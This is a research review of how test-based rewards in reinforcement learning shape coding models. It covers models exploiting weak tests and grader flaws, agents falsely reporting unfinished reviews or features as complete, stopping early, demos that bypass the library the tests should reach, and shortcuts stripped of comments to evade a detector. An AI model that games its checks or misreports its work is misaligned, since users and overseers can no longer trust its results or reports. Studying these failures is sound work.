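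The researchers ran a similar experiment on reading comprehension, using Llama 2 7B. The model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. Here the researchers did train reward models on human ratings, one on judgements of answers to this kind of question and the other on ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers to their own requests.

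| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgements by evaluators | Approval of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena ratings | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Reduced effort does not explain the students' additional mistakes, since they spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

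The training also left the model's incorrect programs with fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity. In one pair of incorrect programs, the one written before the training put its main check in a separate function, so evaluators could easily find the mistake. The one written after it used nested loops and conditions with no helper function. The evaluators couldn't follow this program, so they relied on their own tests, and it passed all of them. It passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier program.

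### What the experiment supports

The experiment gives good evidence that a weak check caused the extra approval of wrong programs. When Wen and colleagues used the same method to train the model with the full set of tests as the reward, correctness rose and approval of wrong programs increased much less.

The code experiment is weaker evidence about human approval of code, because no person's opinion of a program entered the training. In effect, it trained a model on too few tests. The reward does resemble human judgement, though. Its correlation with the students' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two students (0.63) and higher than that of the full set of tests (0.49).

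The more likely explanation for the tangled code is that two easy tests gave the model no reason to keep it tidy. The model can't have learned that tangled code confuses people, because the reward never depended on whether anyone understood the code. Real raters might discourage tangled code by rewarding readability. The published measurements of structure also cover only incorrect programs, so they don't show whether the correct ones became harder to maintain.

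The reading experiment used human ratings, but it has a different weakness. The paper's list of training inputs includes the question and the two answers but not the text. If the model couldn't read the text, it had little chance of finding better answers, and the easiest way to raise its reward was to make its arguments more persuasive. Some improvement was possible, since training on the true answers increased correctness.

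The study is also small and old. Ten students judged short puzzle programs, and the increase in their error rates is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Later research on larger models has cited this result more often than it has replicated it. For example, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) offer it as one possible reason why current agents overstate their work in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, but say they did not test the cause. Kadam's finding that more capable models tend to write more maintainable code is another reason not to assume that today's models would change in the same way.

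### When a model does the grading

Companies can replace human raters with a language model that reads each answer and scores it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases in which a model learned during training to exploit such a judge. In the SALMON project, the assistant began ending its answers by calling them helpful or perfect, and the developers had to add a rule against it. In Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that simulates the output of software tools learned to insert assurances of success. Its scores from the judge rose, but its predictions were no more accurate.

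Some judges are harder to fool. Yang and colleagues also cite a test in which persuasive text with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons against GPT-4's answers. But careful checking is still hard for a current model. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra an agent's report and the full record of the agent's work, and asked it to find false or unsupported claims, it found 59.7% of them. It found 87.0% when it also had instructions on what to compare. A training program that used the simpler request would miss about two in five such claims.

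The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wants. This is an impression from using the model, not a measurement of how OpenAI trained it.

### Do longer answers get better ratings?

People and models both tend to rate longer answers higher. Singhal and colleagues, cited by Kadam, found that most of the improvement in reward during RLHF came from longer responses, and traced this to the reward models. Wen and colleagues summarise one of their experiments, in which the reward model learned from votes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The assistant trained against it wrote longer answers of lower quality.

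Good answers are often longer than poor ones because they cover more of the question, so people often have good reason to prefer long answers. A reward model trained on these preferences can develop a length bias, using length as a shortcut for judging quality. The assistant can then raise its reward by adding text, which may be easier than adding substance.

Training on tests can also lengthen answers, even when no one rates them. The original version of GRPO divides the adjustment for each attempt by the attempt's length, so a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth as much correction per token as a wrong answer of 100 tokens. Kadam cites a study that found this makes responses longer, especially incorrect ones.

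Most of this evidence is about prose and written reasoning, and Kadam notes that neither mechanism has been studied directly for code quality. The closest evidence on programming that Wen and colleagues cite is a comparison of ChatGPT's answers with those on Stack Overflow, a site for programmers. They cite it as an example of people approving flawed answers that are wordy. But an answer about code can be wordy while the code is short, and no one seems to have measured whether long reasoning leads to long programs.

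Length bias is a plausible but unproven cause of the wasteful and repeated lines in SlopCodeBench. If it does affect code, companies can offset it by rewarding brevity, as Cursor does.

### Agents that overstate what they finished

A coding agent usually ends its work with a short report, which may be all the user reads. Smyth and colleagues tested whether such reports are accurate. They asked agents to review a set of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service, and to say how they chose what to examine. All the files fitted into each model's context, so an agent could have read everything.

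The researchers counted a file as opened if even one line found only in that file reached the agent. By this lenient standard, twelve models left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In these incomplete reviews, the models claimed to have finished 52.8% of the time, did not mention the gap 27.5% of the time, and admitted it 19.6% of the time. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest share of misleading reports among its incomplete reviews, at 59.0%, and GPT-5.6-luna had the highest, at 96.2%. More capable models in the same family were no more honest about the gaps.

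The researchers had planted faults in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew that some files remained unchecked.

The rates do not apply to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to require a thorough search, because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made that model's results look worse.

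Evidence from ordinary use is similar but less extreme. Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports from real sessions between developers and agents, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2% of them. They also classified 339 such claims that agents conceded after users challenged them. In 69.3% of these, the agent overstated what its work had achieved. After a challenge, resolving the problem typically took three messages from the user.

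In one session, a developer wanted a drop-down list for choosing a domain. The agent changed one form, checked that the program still built, and reported that all changes were in place. But the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used plain text boxes. A half-finished change to Program B could look complete in the same way.

In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build or improve other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial work or failure was wrong. The sample is small, but if the errors were random, agents would sometimes report less than they had done.

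Reports can also mislead by leaving things out. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, asked questions about the state of 37 coding tasks, including failed attempts, workarounds and remaining risks. Readers with the full record could answer 92.7% of the questions, while those with only the agent's reports could answer 52.0%. The agents answered 93.6% when asked, so they had the information, but users had to make another request to get it. A maintainer who later finds an odd workaround may not be able to ask the agent about it.

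### Is training the cause?

Smyth and colleagues describe two ways training could lead a model to overstate its work, though there are other explanations for overstated reports. In the first, the grader can't tell finished work from a convincing claim, so it rewards both. It may even score an honest report of partial work lower than a false report of complete work. In the second, the grader makes no mistakes, but the training tasks are easy enough that the model always does what it reports, so training never separates doing the work from claiming to have done it. The difference appears only later, on a long task, when the model can claim in one sentence to have done work that takes many steps.

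A grader that compares the report with the record would address the first explanation. Addressing the second would also require harder tasks that models sometimes fail.

OpenAI has given some support to the first explanation. Smyth and colleagues report that the company blamed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for honestly admitting failure. This doesn't seem to have solved the problem, since the later GPT-5.6 models still claimed that 48.4% of their incomplete reviews were full reviews. They might have done worse without the change, but there is no comparable model trained without it.

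*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) suggests a third explanation, that training on code teaches an agent to treat a program that runs as a finished task. The agent in that study worked in business software and almost always reported success, whether or not it had met the business's needs. A wrong field name produced an error at once, but a poor business decision usually produced none. The explanation fits the way test rewards work, but the study did not test it by training agents differently.

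Some false reports may also be ordinary mistakes. An agent can lose track of a long task or believe that a test covered more than it did. In *AgentSWE*, four of the six unsupported reports about newly built agents said that code worked or had passed checks, although the final version had never run. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 real sessions, describes a developer who asked an agent to check item by item that a feature worked. The agent replied that all ten tasks were complete, but when the developer tried the feature, it gave an error because the database lacked a required column. The study could not determine why the agent's report was wrong.

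### Stopping early

An agent may also stop as soon as its work looks finished. Fu describes this in *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, drawing on experience of training large agents. The agent reasons about which tests the evaluation will probably run, writes a couple of easy tests, and declares the task complete when they pass. It ignores unusual cases and may miss the actual requirement.

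Fu gives an extreme example from research at Google DeepMind. An agent had to write its own tests. It wrote one that checked only that an empty list produced an empty list, then wrote a program that always returned an empty list.

Fu does not classify early stopping as reward hacking, because the agent doesn't tamper with the real tests or exploit a loophole. Early stopping could still count under Skalse and colleagues' broader definition if it raised the score and made the result worse. Either way, an agent that stops when its first tests pass won't go back to merge duplicate functions or move scattered rates into one table.

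Fu thinks the problem gets worse as models grow, but gives no counts. Fu also found that better examples in the imitation stage, or forcing the agent to continue, helped a lot, so at least some agents can do more than they deliver. Smyth and colleagues cite related research in which training on short episodes led agents to stop early, even when they had room to continue.

The most direct evidence about training comes from a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. As Fu describes it, the researchers followed a model similar to o3 through reinforcement learning on coding and other abilities, with no safety training. Later versions more often did what they predicted the grader would reward, even against the wishes of the user or developer. Their honesty also came to depend more on whether they predicted a reward for it. Measuring how much of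 the change came from the grader would require a second run with a different reward.

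## What does a reward for passing tests leave out?

A reward for passing tests leaves out every quality of a program that doesn't change the test results, including how easy it is to understand and modify. If the tests are weak, the reward also leaves out part of the task. Several research groups have trained the same model under different rewards, and their results show that weak tests can teach a model to pass without doing the task. There is much less direct evidence that test rewards make working code harder to maintain.

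### From test results to a change in the model

*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual reward for passing tests, which is 1 for a program that passes every test and 0 for any other program. GRPO then converts each reward into an advantage, which is how many standard deviations the reward is above or below the group's average.

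Suppose the model writes four programs for the shop that charges 1 euro to send a letter and 5 euros to send a parcel. The trainers have ten tests of the price. Five are for letters, three are for a single parcel and two are for several parcels.

| Program | Tests passed | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: keeps the rates in one table | 10 of 10 | 1 | +1 |
| B: repeats the rates in two formulas | 10 of 10 | 1 | +1 |
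| C: charges 5 euros for any number of parcels | 8 of 10 | 0 | −1 |
| D: keeps the rates in one table, but with 2 euros for a letter | 5 of 10 | 0 | −1 |

The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so a program that passes gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and a program that fails gets (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. Tidy Program A and tangled Program B both pass, so both get +1. The advantage applies to the whole program, so training makes B's duplicated formula more probable along with the arithmetic that made it pass.

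This doesn't depend on the details of GRPO. Li and colleagues also used RLOO, which compares each program's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. Programs A and B would each get 1 − 1/3 = +0.67, and C and D would each get 0 − 2/3 = −0.67.

If all four programs pass, every advantage is zero, so the reward does not steer a model that always solves a problem away from Program B's structure.

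### What decides the style instead

Since these tests can't distinguish Program A from Program B, other influences affect which one the model tends to write, including how often it already writes each kind. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, three programs like B pass, one like A passes, and four others fail. Each passing program gets an advantage of +1, so B's structure gets three times as much total reinforcement as A's. A reward that treats two styles equally can therefore make the more common one even more common.

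A reward for passing tests can still favour tidy code indirectly. If duplicated formulas lead to more mistakes, programs like A will pass more often. This is more likely in long tasks, where the model has to change its own code before the tests run. It could partly explain Kadam's finding that more capable models tend to write more maintainable code, but nobody has tested that explanation.

The original GRPO also favours short answers among correct ones, because it divides by length. This is the same division that weakens the correction of long wrong answers. A passing program of 100 tokens gets ten times as much encouragement per token as a passing program of 1,000. Short code isn't always easy to maintain, though, and a program can be short because it ignores unusual cases.

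Trainers can also add terms to the reward. In one experiment, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026, *HACKTRACE*) subtracted 0.003 for every 100 characters of code. The effect of this penalty depends on the group, even though the penalty is small next to the reward of 1 for passing. The table compares programs of 200 and 400 characters, which lose 0.006 and 0.012.

| Group | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
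| One short and one long program pass, one short and one long program fail | 0.994, 0.988, −0.006, −0.012 | +1.01, +0.99, −0.99, −1.01 |
| Two short and two long programs, all pass | 0.994, 0.994, 0.988, 0.988 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |

The length term barely matters while some programs in the group fail. Once they all pass, GRPO divides by a tiny standard deviation, so a long program gets the same −1 that a failing program would get in a mixed group. A small readability term would gain influence in the same way.

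Added judgements can also make code worse. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team trained a model to build web pages and compared three AI judges as the source of the reward. Two were static judges, given only the source code and fixed screenshots. Under these, the model learned to raise its scores by writing longer and longer styling and script code. The third, an interactive judge, scored recordings of a program clicking, scrolling and filling in forms on the page in a browser. Under this judge, code length stayed stable and the model did better on test problems.

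This is more direct evidence of length bias in code than the studies of prose provide. The same training produced longer code under one kind of judge than under another, so the judge caused the difference. But the team measured only the code's length, not how hard it was to maintain.

### Does partial credit help?

An all-or-nothing reward treats a program that fails one test like a program that fails all of them. On hard problems, every program in a group may fail at least one, and then the model learns nothing. A common remedy is the pass-rate reward:

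pass-rate reward = tests passed / all tests

Li and colleagues compared the two rewards in otherwise identical training runs. They used three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters and two collections of programming puzzles, and had each model write 16 programs per problem. The table shows the percentage of new problems that the trained models solved in a single attempt and the percentage they solved at least once in 16 attempts.

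| Model and method | One attempt: all-or-nothing | One attempt: pass rate | 16 attempts: all-or-nothing | 16 attempts: pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

In the GRPO runs with the DeepSeek model, the pass-rate reward sped up early learning, but the advantage disappeared as training went on. Neither giving harder tests more weight nor switching to the all-or-nothing reward after a third of the training helped. The two rewards led to the same outcome on 97% of the training problems in the DeepSeek GRPO runs, so partial credit didn't let the model solve a new set of problems.

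The shop example shows why partial credit can mislead. Program C passes eight tests and Program D passes five, although D needs one digit changed and C has the wrong formula for parcels. If a group has two programs like C and two like D, each C gets a reward of 0.8 and an advantage of +1, while each D gets a reward of 0.5 and an advantage of −1. Training then favours the faulty formula over the nearly correct program. With the all-or-nothing reward, all four programs would get the same reward, so the group would have no effect on training.

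Li and colleagues found this pattern often. For 392 problems where no program in the group had passed every test, they had another model, DeepSeek-R1, compare each program with a correct solution. It labelled a program helpful if a small repair would fix it, and harmful if it used an unsuitable method, was too slow or had been fitted to the tests. In 225 of these problems, the pass-rate reward encouraged at least one harmful program and discouraged at least one helpful one. In one case, a brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time.

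The comparison is good evidence about the reward, because only the reward differed between the runs. It covers small models and short puzzles, so partial credit may work better for large projects where a complete pass is rare. Neither reward helps with maintainability, because Programs A and B score 1 under both.

### Neglected quality and exploited tests

Program B works, but it lacks a quality that the tests don't measure. Program C doesn't work, yet it would get the full reward if the trainers had written only the eight tests it passes. A test with two parcels exposes its error. Better tests can therefore catch wrong code that would otherwise pass, but they can't catch poor structure in a program like B, which gives the right answer on any test of the current prices.

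Wrong code can pass the tests by accident or because the model took a shortcut. *The Verification Horizon* uses "reward hacking" only for the shortcut, such as finding a published fix or altering the tests. Program C could come from a misunderstanding of the price list. The reward is the same either way, so training encourages the mistake as much as it would a deliberate trick.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 solved tasks from the data used to train the open coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B by imitation. In 19.4% of them, the code change passed its tests but behaved differently from the real fix in a situation described in the bug report. A model that imitates these examples learns from wrong code before reinforcement learning begins.

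*Countdown-Code* (2026) provides a way to study how models can learn this habit by imitation. Its model is given a number puzzle and can earn the reward either with correct arithmetic or by exploiting the test program, and the researchers measure the two separately. Models that learned to exploit the puzzle's tests also exploited tests on other coding benchmarks.

A shortcut doesn't have to produce bad code. An agent that finds and copies the fix a project's maintainers wrote hasn't solved the problem itself, but the result may be easy to maintain. Figures on reward hacking are therefore a poor guide to the quality of an assistant's code.

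The Qwen Team also counted several kinds of suspicious behaviour in its Qwen-Turbo model's attempts at training tasks. The model passed the tests in 60.0% of all attempts. It fitted its code to the visible tests in 30.0% of attempts, but only 51.6% of those passed. It retrieved an existing solution in 4.3% of attempts, and 72.3% of those passed.

These figures are correlations, and the pass rate may be lower because the model fits its code to visible tests mainly when a problem is too hard. Still, the figures suggest that the most common shortcut isn't always the one that training rewards most.

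### Training the same model with and without a weakness

An experiment with Qwen3-4B, a small model, comes close to changing only the reward. The model solved medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. In some runs but not others, the grader had a flaw that let a submission interfere with its own grading. The instructions never mentioned the flaw.

Before training, the model exploited the flaw or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. The rate stayed near zero in models trained without the flaw. With the flaw, every model learned to exploit it within about 80 to 100 training steps, and the trained models did so in 79% of their answers. In another 14%, they gave a correct answer but still tried to interfere with the grading. Since the runs differed only in whether the flaw was present, this is strong evidence that the exploitable reward caused the behaviour.

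The researchers then compared several ways of preventing it, with three runs of each:

- **Penalty:** the model loses reward whenever a detector flags an answer. With a perfect detector, exploitation stayed near 0%.
- **Screening:** flagged answers don't count in training at all. With a perfect detector, exploitation rose only to 0.9%.
- **Inoculation prompting:** during training, an instruction presents exploitation as acceptable, and the researchers remove it afterwards. The aim is to stop the model from learning to exploit tests when nobody has asked it to. Results varied widely from run to run.

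With a perfect detector, both penalties and screening left the model slightly better at solving problems than training without the flaw. Real detectors make mistakes, and a language model used as the detector was right only about half the time during training. Penalties based on its judgments still gave some protection, but when the researchers used it for screening, the model being trained learned to exploit the flaw in two of three runs. With both methods, that model also learned less about programming, partly because the detector flagged honest answers.

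A penalty can also be too small. In this experiment, a correctly formatted answer earned 0.5 points and passing the tests earned another 3. If a detector caught 90% of exploits and each one it caught lost the 3 points, the average reward for an exploit was:

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest but wrong answer earned a reward of 0.5. Exploiting the flaw still earned a higher reward than that, and the model learned to exploit it in one of the three runs with this detector.

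#### Passing one visible test

Jiang and colleagues studied a weakness closer to ordinary practice, a test set that is too small. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on 574 short Python problems. Each request showed the model one test and hid the rest. The reward depended on passing the visible test, with the small length penalty described above. They repeated the training ten times with different random seeds (the starting values for a run's random choices), then tried the models on 60 new problems.

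None of the ten models learned to solve the problems. Seven passed the visible test on 90% to 100% of the problems but passed the full set of tests on only one problem out of 60. Two others passed no tests, and the last passed 8.3% of the visible tests and none of the full sets.

The researchers also ran ten seeds with a penalty from a detector that reads the model's internal activity. Only two of these models still had a large gap between the visible test and the full set, and seven passed both at similar rates. The average share of problems on which a model passed every test rose from about 1% to 29%. The detector penalty therefore changed what the models learned, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the original behaviour came from the single test and how much from the length penalty. The length penalty may have contributed, because code that handles only one example tends to be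 short, and GRPO magnifies small differences in reward when every program passes.

In a separate set of runs, Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on competition problems with tests that the model could see but not edit. Without a penalty, 82–91% of its passing solutions were shortcuts, depending on the settings. With a strong penalty, that fell to 1–5%, and honest passes rose from 5–8% of all attempts to 27–32%. But the instructions in these runs explicitly allowed the model to recognise the examples and print their answers. Before any training, the model took such shortcuts in about 22% of attempts with that permission and 0.9% without it. The runs are therefore good evidence about penalties, but weaker evidence about what a model would learn under ordinary instructions.

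The strength of the penalty mattered here too. The detector gives each program a score between 0 and 1, and training subtracts that score times a weight from the reward. With a weight of 0.5, shortcuts that passed the tests had an average detector score of 0.88, so they still received an average reward of 1 − 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.56, while a failing program received about −0.08. Shortcuts still made up 81% of passing solutions.

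A penalty can even make code less informative, by removing the comments that would warn a reader about shortcuts but not the shortcuts themselves. The researchers tried a simple detector that scored programs by the words in them. In the original data, 93% of the shortcuts of this kind had a comment identifying them as shortcuts. After longer training against this detector, the model's shortcuts mostly had no comments, and the detector gave 339 of 344 of them a low score. Shortcuts rose again to 46% of passing programs in training.

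Another detector gave honest programs high scores as well. In ten long runs that used it with a heavy penalty, writing nothing became safer than writing correct code, and the share of attempts with no program rose from 41% to 90%.

#### Shortcuts in larger tasks

The Qwen Team ran a similar comparison on tasks from real software projects. It trained Qwen-Turbo with and without a monitor that checked each step of the agent's work and reduced the reward for suspicious steps, such as looking up the original fix. The table shows averages over three versions of SWE-bench. The first row is the sum of the other two.

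| Result | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |

The model trained with the monitor solved far more problems legitimately, but a company that looked only at test results would choose the model trained without it. Without the monitor, legitimate solutions fell sharply late in training, while the overall pass rate could stay high.

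The monitor had a causal effect, but the size of that effect is uncertain because the same monitor supplied the penalty and classified the results. Any shortcut it missed counted as a legitimate solution. The team reduced this problem by reviewing new attempts during training and adding the shortcuts they found to the monitor's list.

The team also removed training tasks whose descriptions were unclear or didn't match their tests. Training on the remaining tasks gave better results on two of the three benchmarks and similar results on the third. A test reward therefore leaves out information about the task, among other things, and trainers can partly restore that information by choosing tasks more carefully.

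### Why some models don't learn to exploit tests

Models don't always learn to exploit weak tests. The research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems whose graders had 26 kinds of deliberate weakness. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many attempts to train Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to exploit these weaknesses through reinforcement learning. The models learned to do so very slowly or not at all unless instructed to look for weaknesses. In one run, measured exploitation grew five times more slowly than the reward. Some of the growth in measured exploitation came from honest programs whose mistakes the weak tests missed, rather than from deliberate exploitation.

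The group then trained models by imitation on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13 kinds. When asked to look for weaknesses, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS exploited about 25% and Qwen fewer than 5%. Models that are similarly good at finding exploits can therefore differ greatly in how readily they use them.

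These results seem to conflict with the LeetCode experiment, which used a smaller model from the same Qwen 3 family. A likely explanation is that reinforcement learning can only encourage behaviour that the model already sometimes produces. In the LeetCode experiment, the model wrote 256 answers per training step, so a rate of 0.09% meant about one exploit or attempted exploit every four steps. The same exploit then worked on every problem. EleutherAI's graders had many different weaknesses, so an exploit that succeeded on one problem often helped little with the next.

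Larger models can learn a wide range of exploits without being told about them. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, the model Cursor also started from, on a varied set of coding tasks with exploitable rewards. They ordered the tasks to help the models discover exploits but never described any. Both models learned to exploit the tasks reliably and often exploited new coding tasks too, although they sometimes missed opportunities the researchers thought were obvious. Kimi K2.5 never discovered an exploit in one group of tasks based on real software projects.

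Partway through training, Yudelson and Ivanov also added an instruction that strongly prohibited exploiting the tests. Exploitation and reward both dropped for a while, then rose again as training continued and the reward outweighed the instruction. Almost all the tasks involved software, and the learned habit of exploiting tests was much weaker outside it. The models showed no sign of wider harmful behaviour.

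Whether a weak test reward leads to exploitation therefore depends on the model, how easily it can find an exploit by chance, and how often the same exploit works. None of these experiments measured whether correct programs became harder to maintain. They show that a reward can change a model's code in ways the reward's designers didn't want, but not that test rewards cause the duplication and tangled structure found in real projects.

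### Comparing finished models

Most people use finished models, whose makers have combined many kinds of training. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 such models multi-step tasks, including processing data, searching logs and making programs faster. Each task had an honest solution and at least one possible shortcut, such as skipping a required step and making up its result.

The most informative comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that share their design and pretraining. V3's later training relied mainly on imitation, while R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. R1-Zero took shortcuts in 13.9% of cases, compared with 0.6% for V3, and had the higher rate in all four groups of tasks.

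This is a correlation, as Thaman acknowledges, because the two models differ in all their later training. R1-Zero's higher rate could come from its reinforcement learning, its lack of imitation training, or both. Other companies' models show a similar pattern. The rate was 0.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 11.8% for its reasoning model o3, but those models differ in even more ways.

Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily lead to a high rate of shortcuts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, also trained with it, took none on the standard tasks. On harder versions with the same possible shortcuts, their rates rose to 1.8% and 1.2%, and the rates of the other 11 models also rose. Thaman concludes that shortcuts become more attractive as honest solutions take more work.

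The benchmark gives clearer evidence about the conditions of use because Thaman also changed the tasks while keeping the models the same. The changes included restricting access to files and protecting the grading. The average rate of shortcuts fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) covers a wider range of tasks, including some that don't involve code. It concludes that reinforcement learning for reasoning makes models exploit the wording of a task substantially more often. Among the leading models it tested, Grok 4 had the highest rates and Claude models the lowest, so each company's choices probably matter too.

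#### What the developers report

Developers publish some figures in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic tested how often Claude Mythos Preview cheated on coding problems it couldn't solve honestly. The summary page *Reward Hacking* gives the results alongside those of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | No instruction about cheating | Instructed not to cheat |
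|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |

These rates don't apply to ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. The newer model cheated less often, though the results don't show which part of its training caused this. The instruction reduced that model's cheating rate by almost half.

According to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of Anthropic's later report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, researchers looked at coding tasks where the risk of exploiting the grader was high. In about 24% of the training episodes, they found signs that the model had registered that it was being graded without saying so, and 6% were actively exploitative. A model can know about the tests and still solve the problem properly, so the 24% figure does not measure how often the code was fitted to the tests.

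OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a related behaviour that it calls verbalized metagaming, in which a model's written reasoning discusses how someone will grade or reward its work. OpenAI later added a warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

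## How do the tests and instructions in front of an assistant change what it delivers?

An assistant that can run tests while it works usually delivers more working features, but it may build only what the tests check. Adding one sentence to the instructions can make a model far less likely to fit its code to a faulty test. Experiments on these effects keep the model fixed and change the tests or the wording of the instructions.

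### A library that the tests never reach

Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, gave two coding agents the same job under three conditions. The agents had to rebuild a web-page table from Microsoft's Fluent UI collection. The table has sorting, row selection, adjustable columns and keyboard navigation, and its roughly 5,800 lines of code use React, a framework for building web pages. The new version had to use another framework, Angular, and be a library, which is a set of parts that developers can use in their own applications. The task description explicitly ruled out a single large demo. The agents could read the original code to settle any question about how the table should behave.

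The researchers had 222 tests that operated the table in a browser and checked whether it behaved like the original. The table can respond to a click only when a page displays it, so the tests ran on a demo application built around the library.

In the first condition, the agents had no access to these tests and had to check their own work. In the second, they could run the tests at any time and see each test's name and result, but not its code. The instructions told them to use the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". In the third, the instructions left out that warning and some advice on how to work, and told the agents to stop once the tests passed and they had covered what the task required.

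Both agents were versions of GitHub's Copilot CLI, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. Each did the job three times under each condition, for 18 runs in all.

A high score on such tests doesn't guarantee a working library. The shop example shows why:

```python
# The library that other developers will use
def price(kind, n): return n * RATES[kind]

# The demo page, the only code that the tests run
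def show_price(kind, n): return n * 5 if kind == "parcel" else n
```

The tests pass because the demo page shows the right price. But the page never calls `price`, so the tests would still pass if that function were wrong or missing. If the shop raises the parcel rate in the library's table, the demo will still charge 5 euros.

Ma and colleagues looked for this pattern in four parts of the table: selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. Each part has to track something, such as which rows the user has selected. They recorded a bypass if the library had working code for a part but the demo never called it, or if only the demo had such code.

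| Agent | Condition | Tests passed, of 222 (three runs) | Parts bypassed, of 4 (three runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No tests | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Tests, with warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Tests, no warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | No tests | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Tests, with warning | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
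| GPT-5.5 | Tests, no warning | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Without access to the tests, the agents delivered real but incomplete libraries. They wrote their own unit tests, but these didn't cover using the table in a browser. When the agents had access to the tests, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222, but in seven of those 11 the demo bypassed at least one part of the library. The score doesn't reflect this difference. Claude scored 222 both with a demo that used the library for all four parts and with one that bypassed three of them.

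To check the audit, the researchers disabled library code and ran the tests again. In the shop example, this would mean making `price` do nothing. When they disabled column resizing in one of GPT-5.5's libraries, all 29 resizing tests still passed. The same change to a library that Claude's demo did use made 12 of the 29 tests fail. The audit had found 12 parts with unused library code, and disabling that code never changed a test result. The other eight bypassed parts had no working library code to disable. Disabling code in three parts that the demo did use always made tests fail. This is strong evidence that the audit correctly identified the unused code.

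A developer who installs one of these libraries gets code that the 222 tests never ran. As in Program B, the same behaviour also exists in two places, so a fix to one copy doesn't reach the other.

One GPT-5.5 run produced a single file of 1,758 lines instead of a library. In its final message, the agent still listed standalone table parts, sorting, selection and resizing as finished, and reported that all the tests had passed.

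Access to the tests also changed smaller things that maintainers rely on. Each of Claude's three runs without access included the file needed to publish the library and 10 or 11 files of unit tests. None of its six runs with access included either, even the four whose demos used the library throughout. GPT-5.5 also wrote no unit tests of its own when it had access.

### What the 18 runs can support

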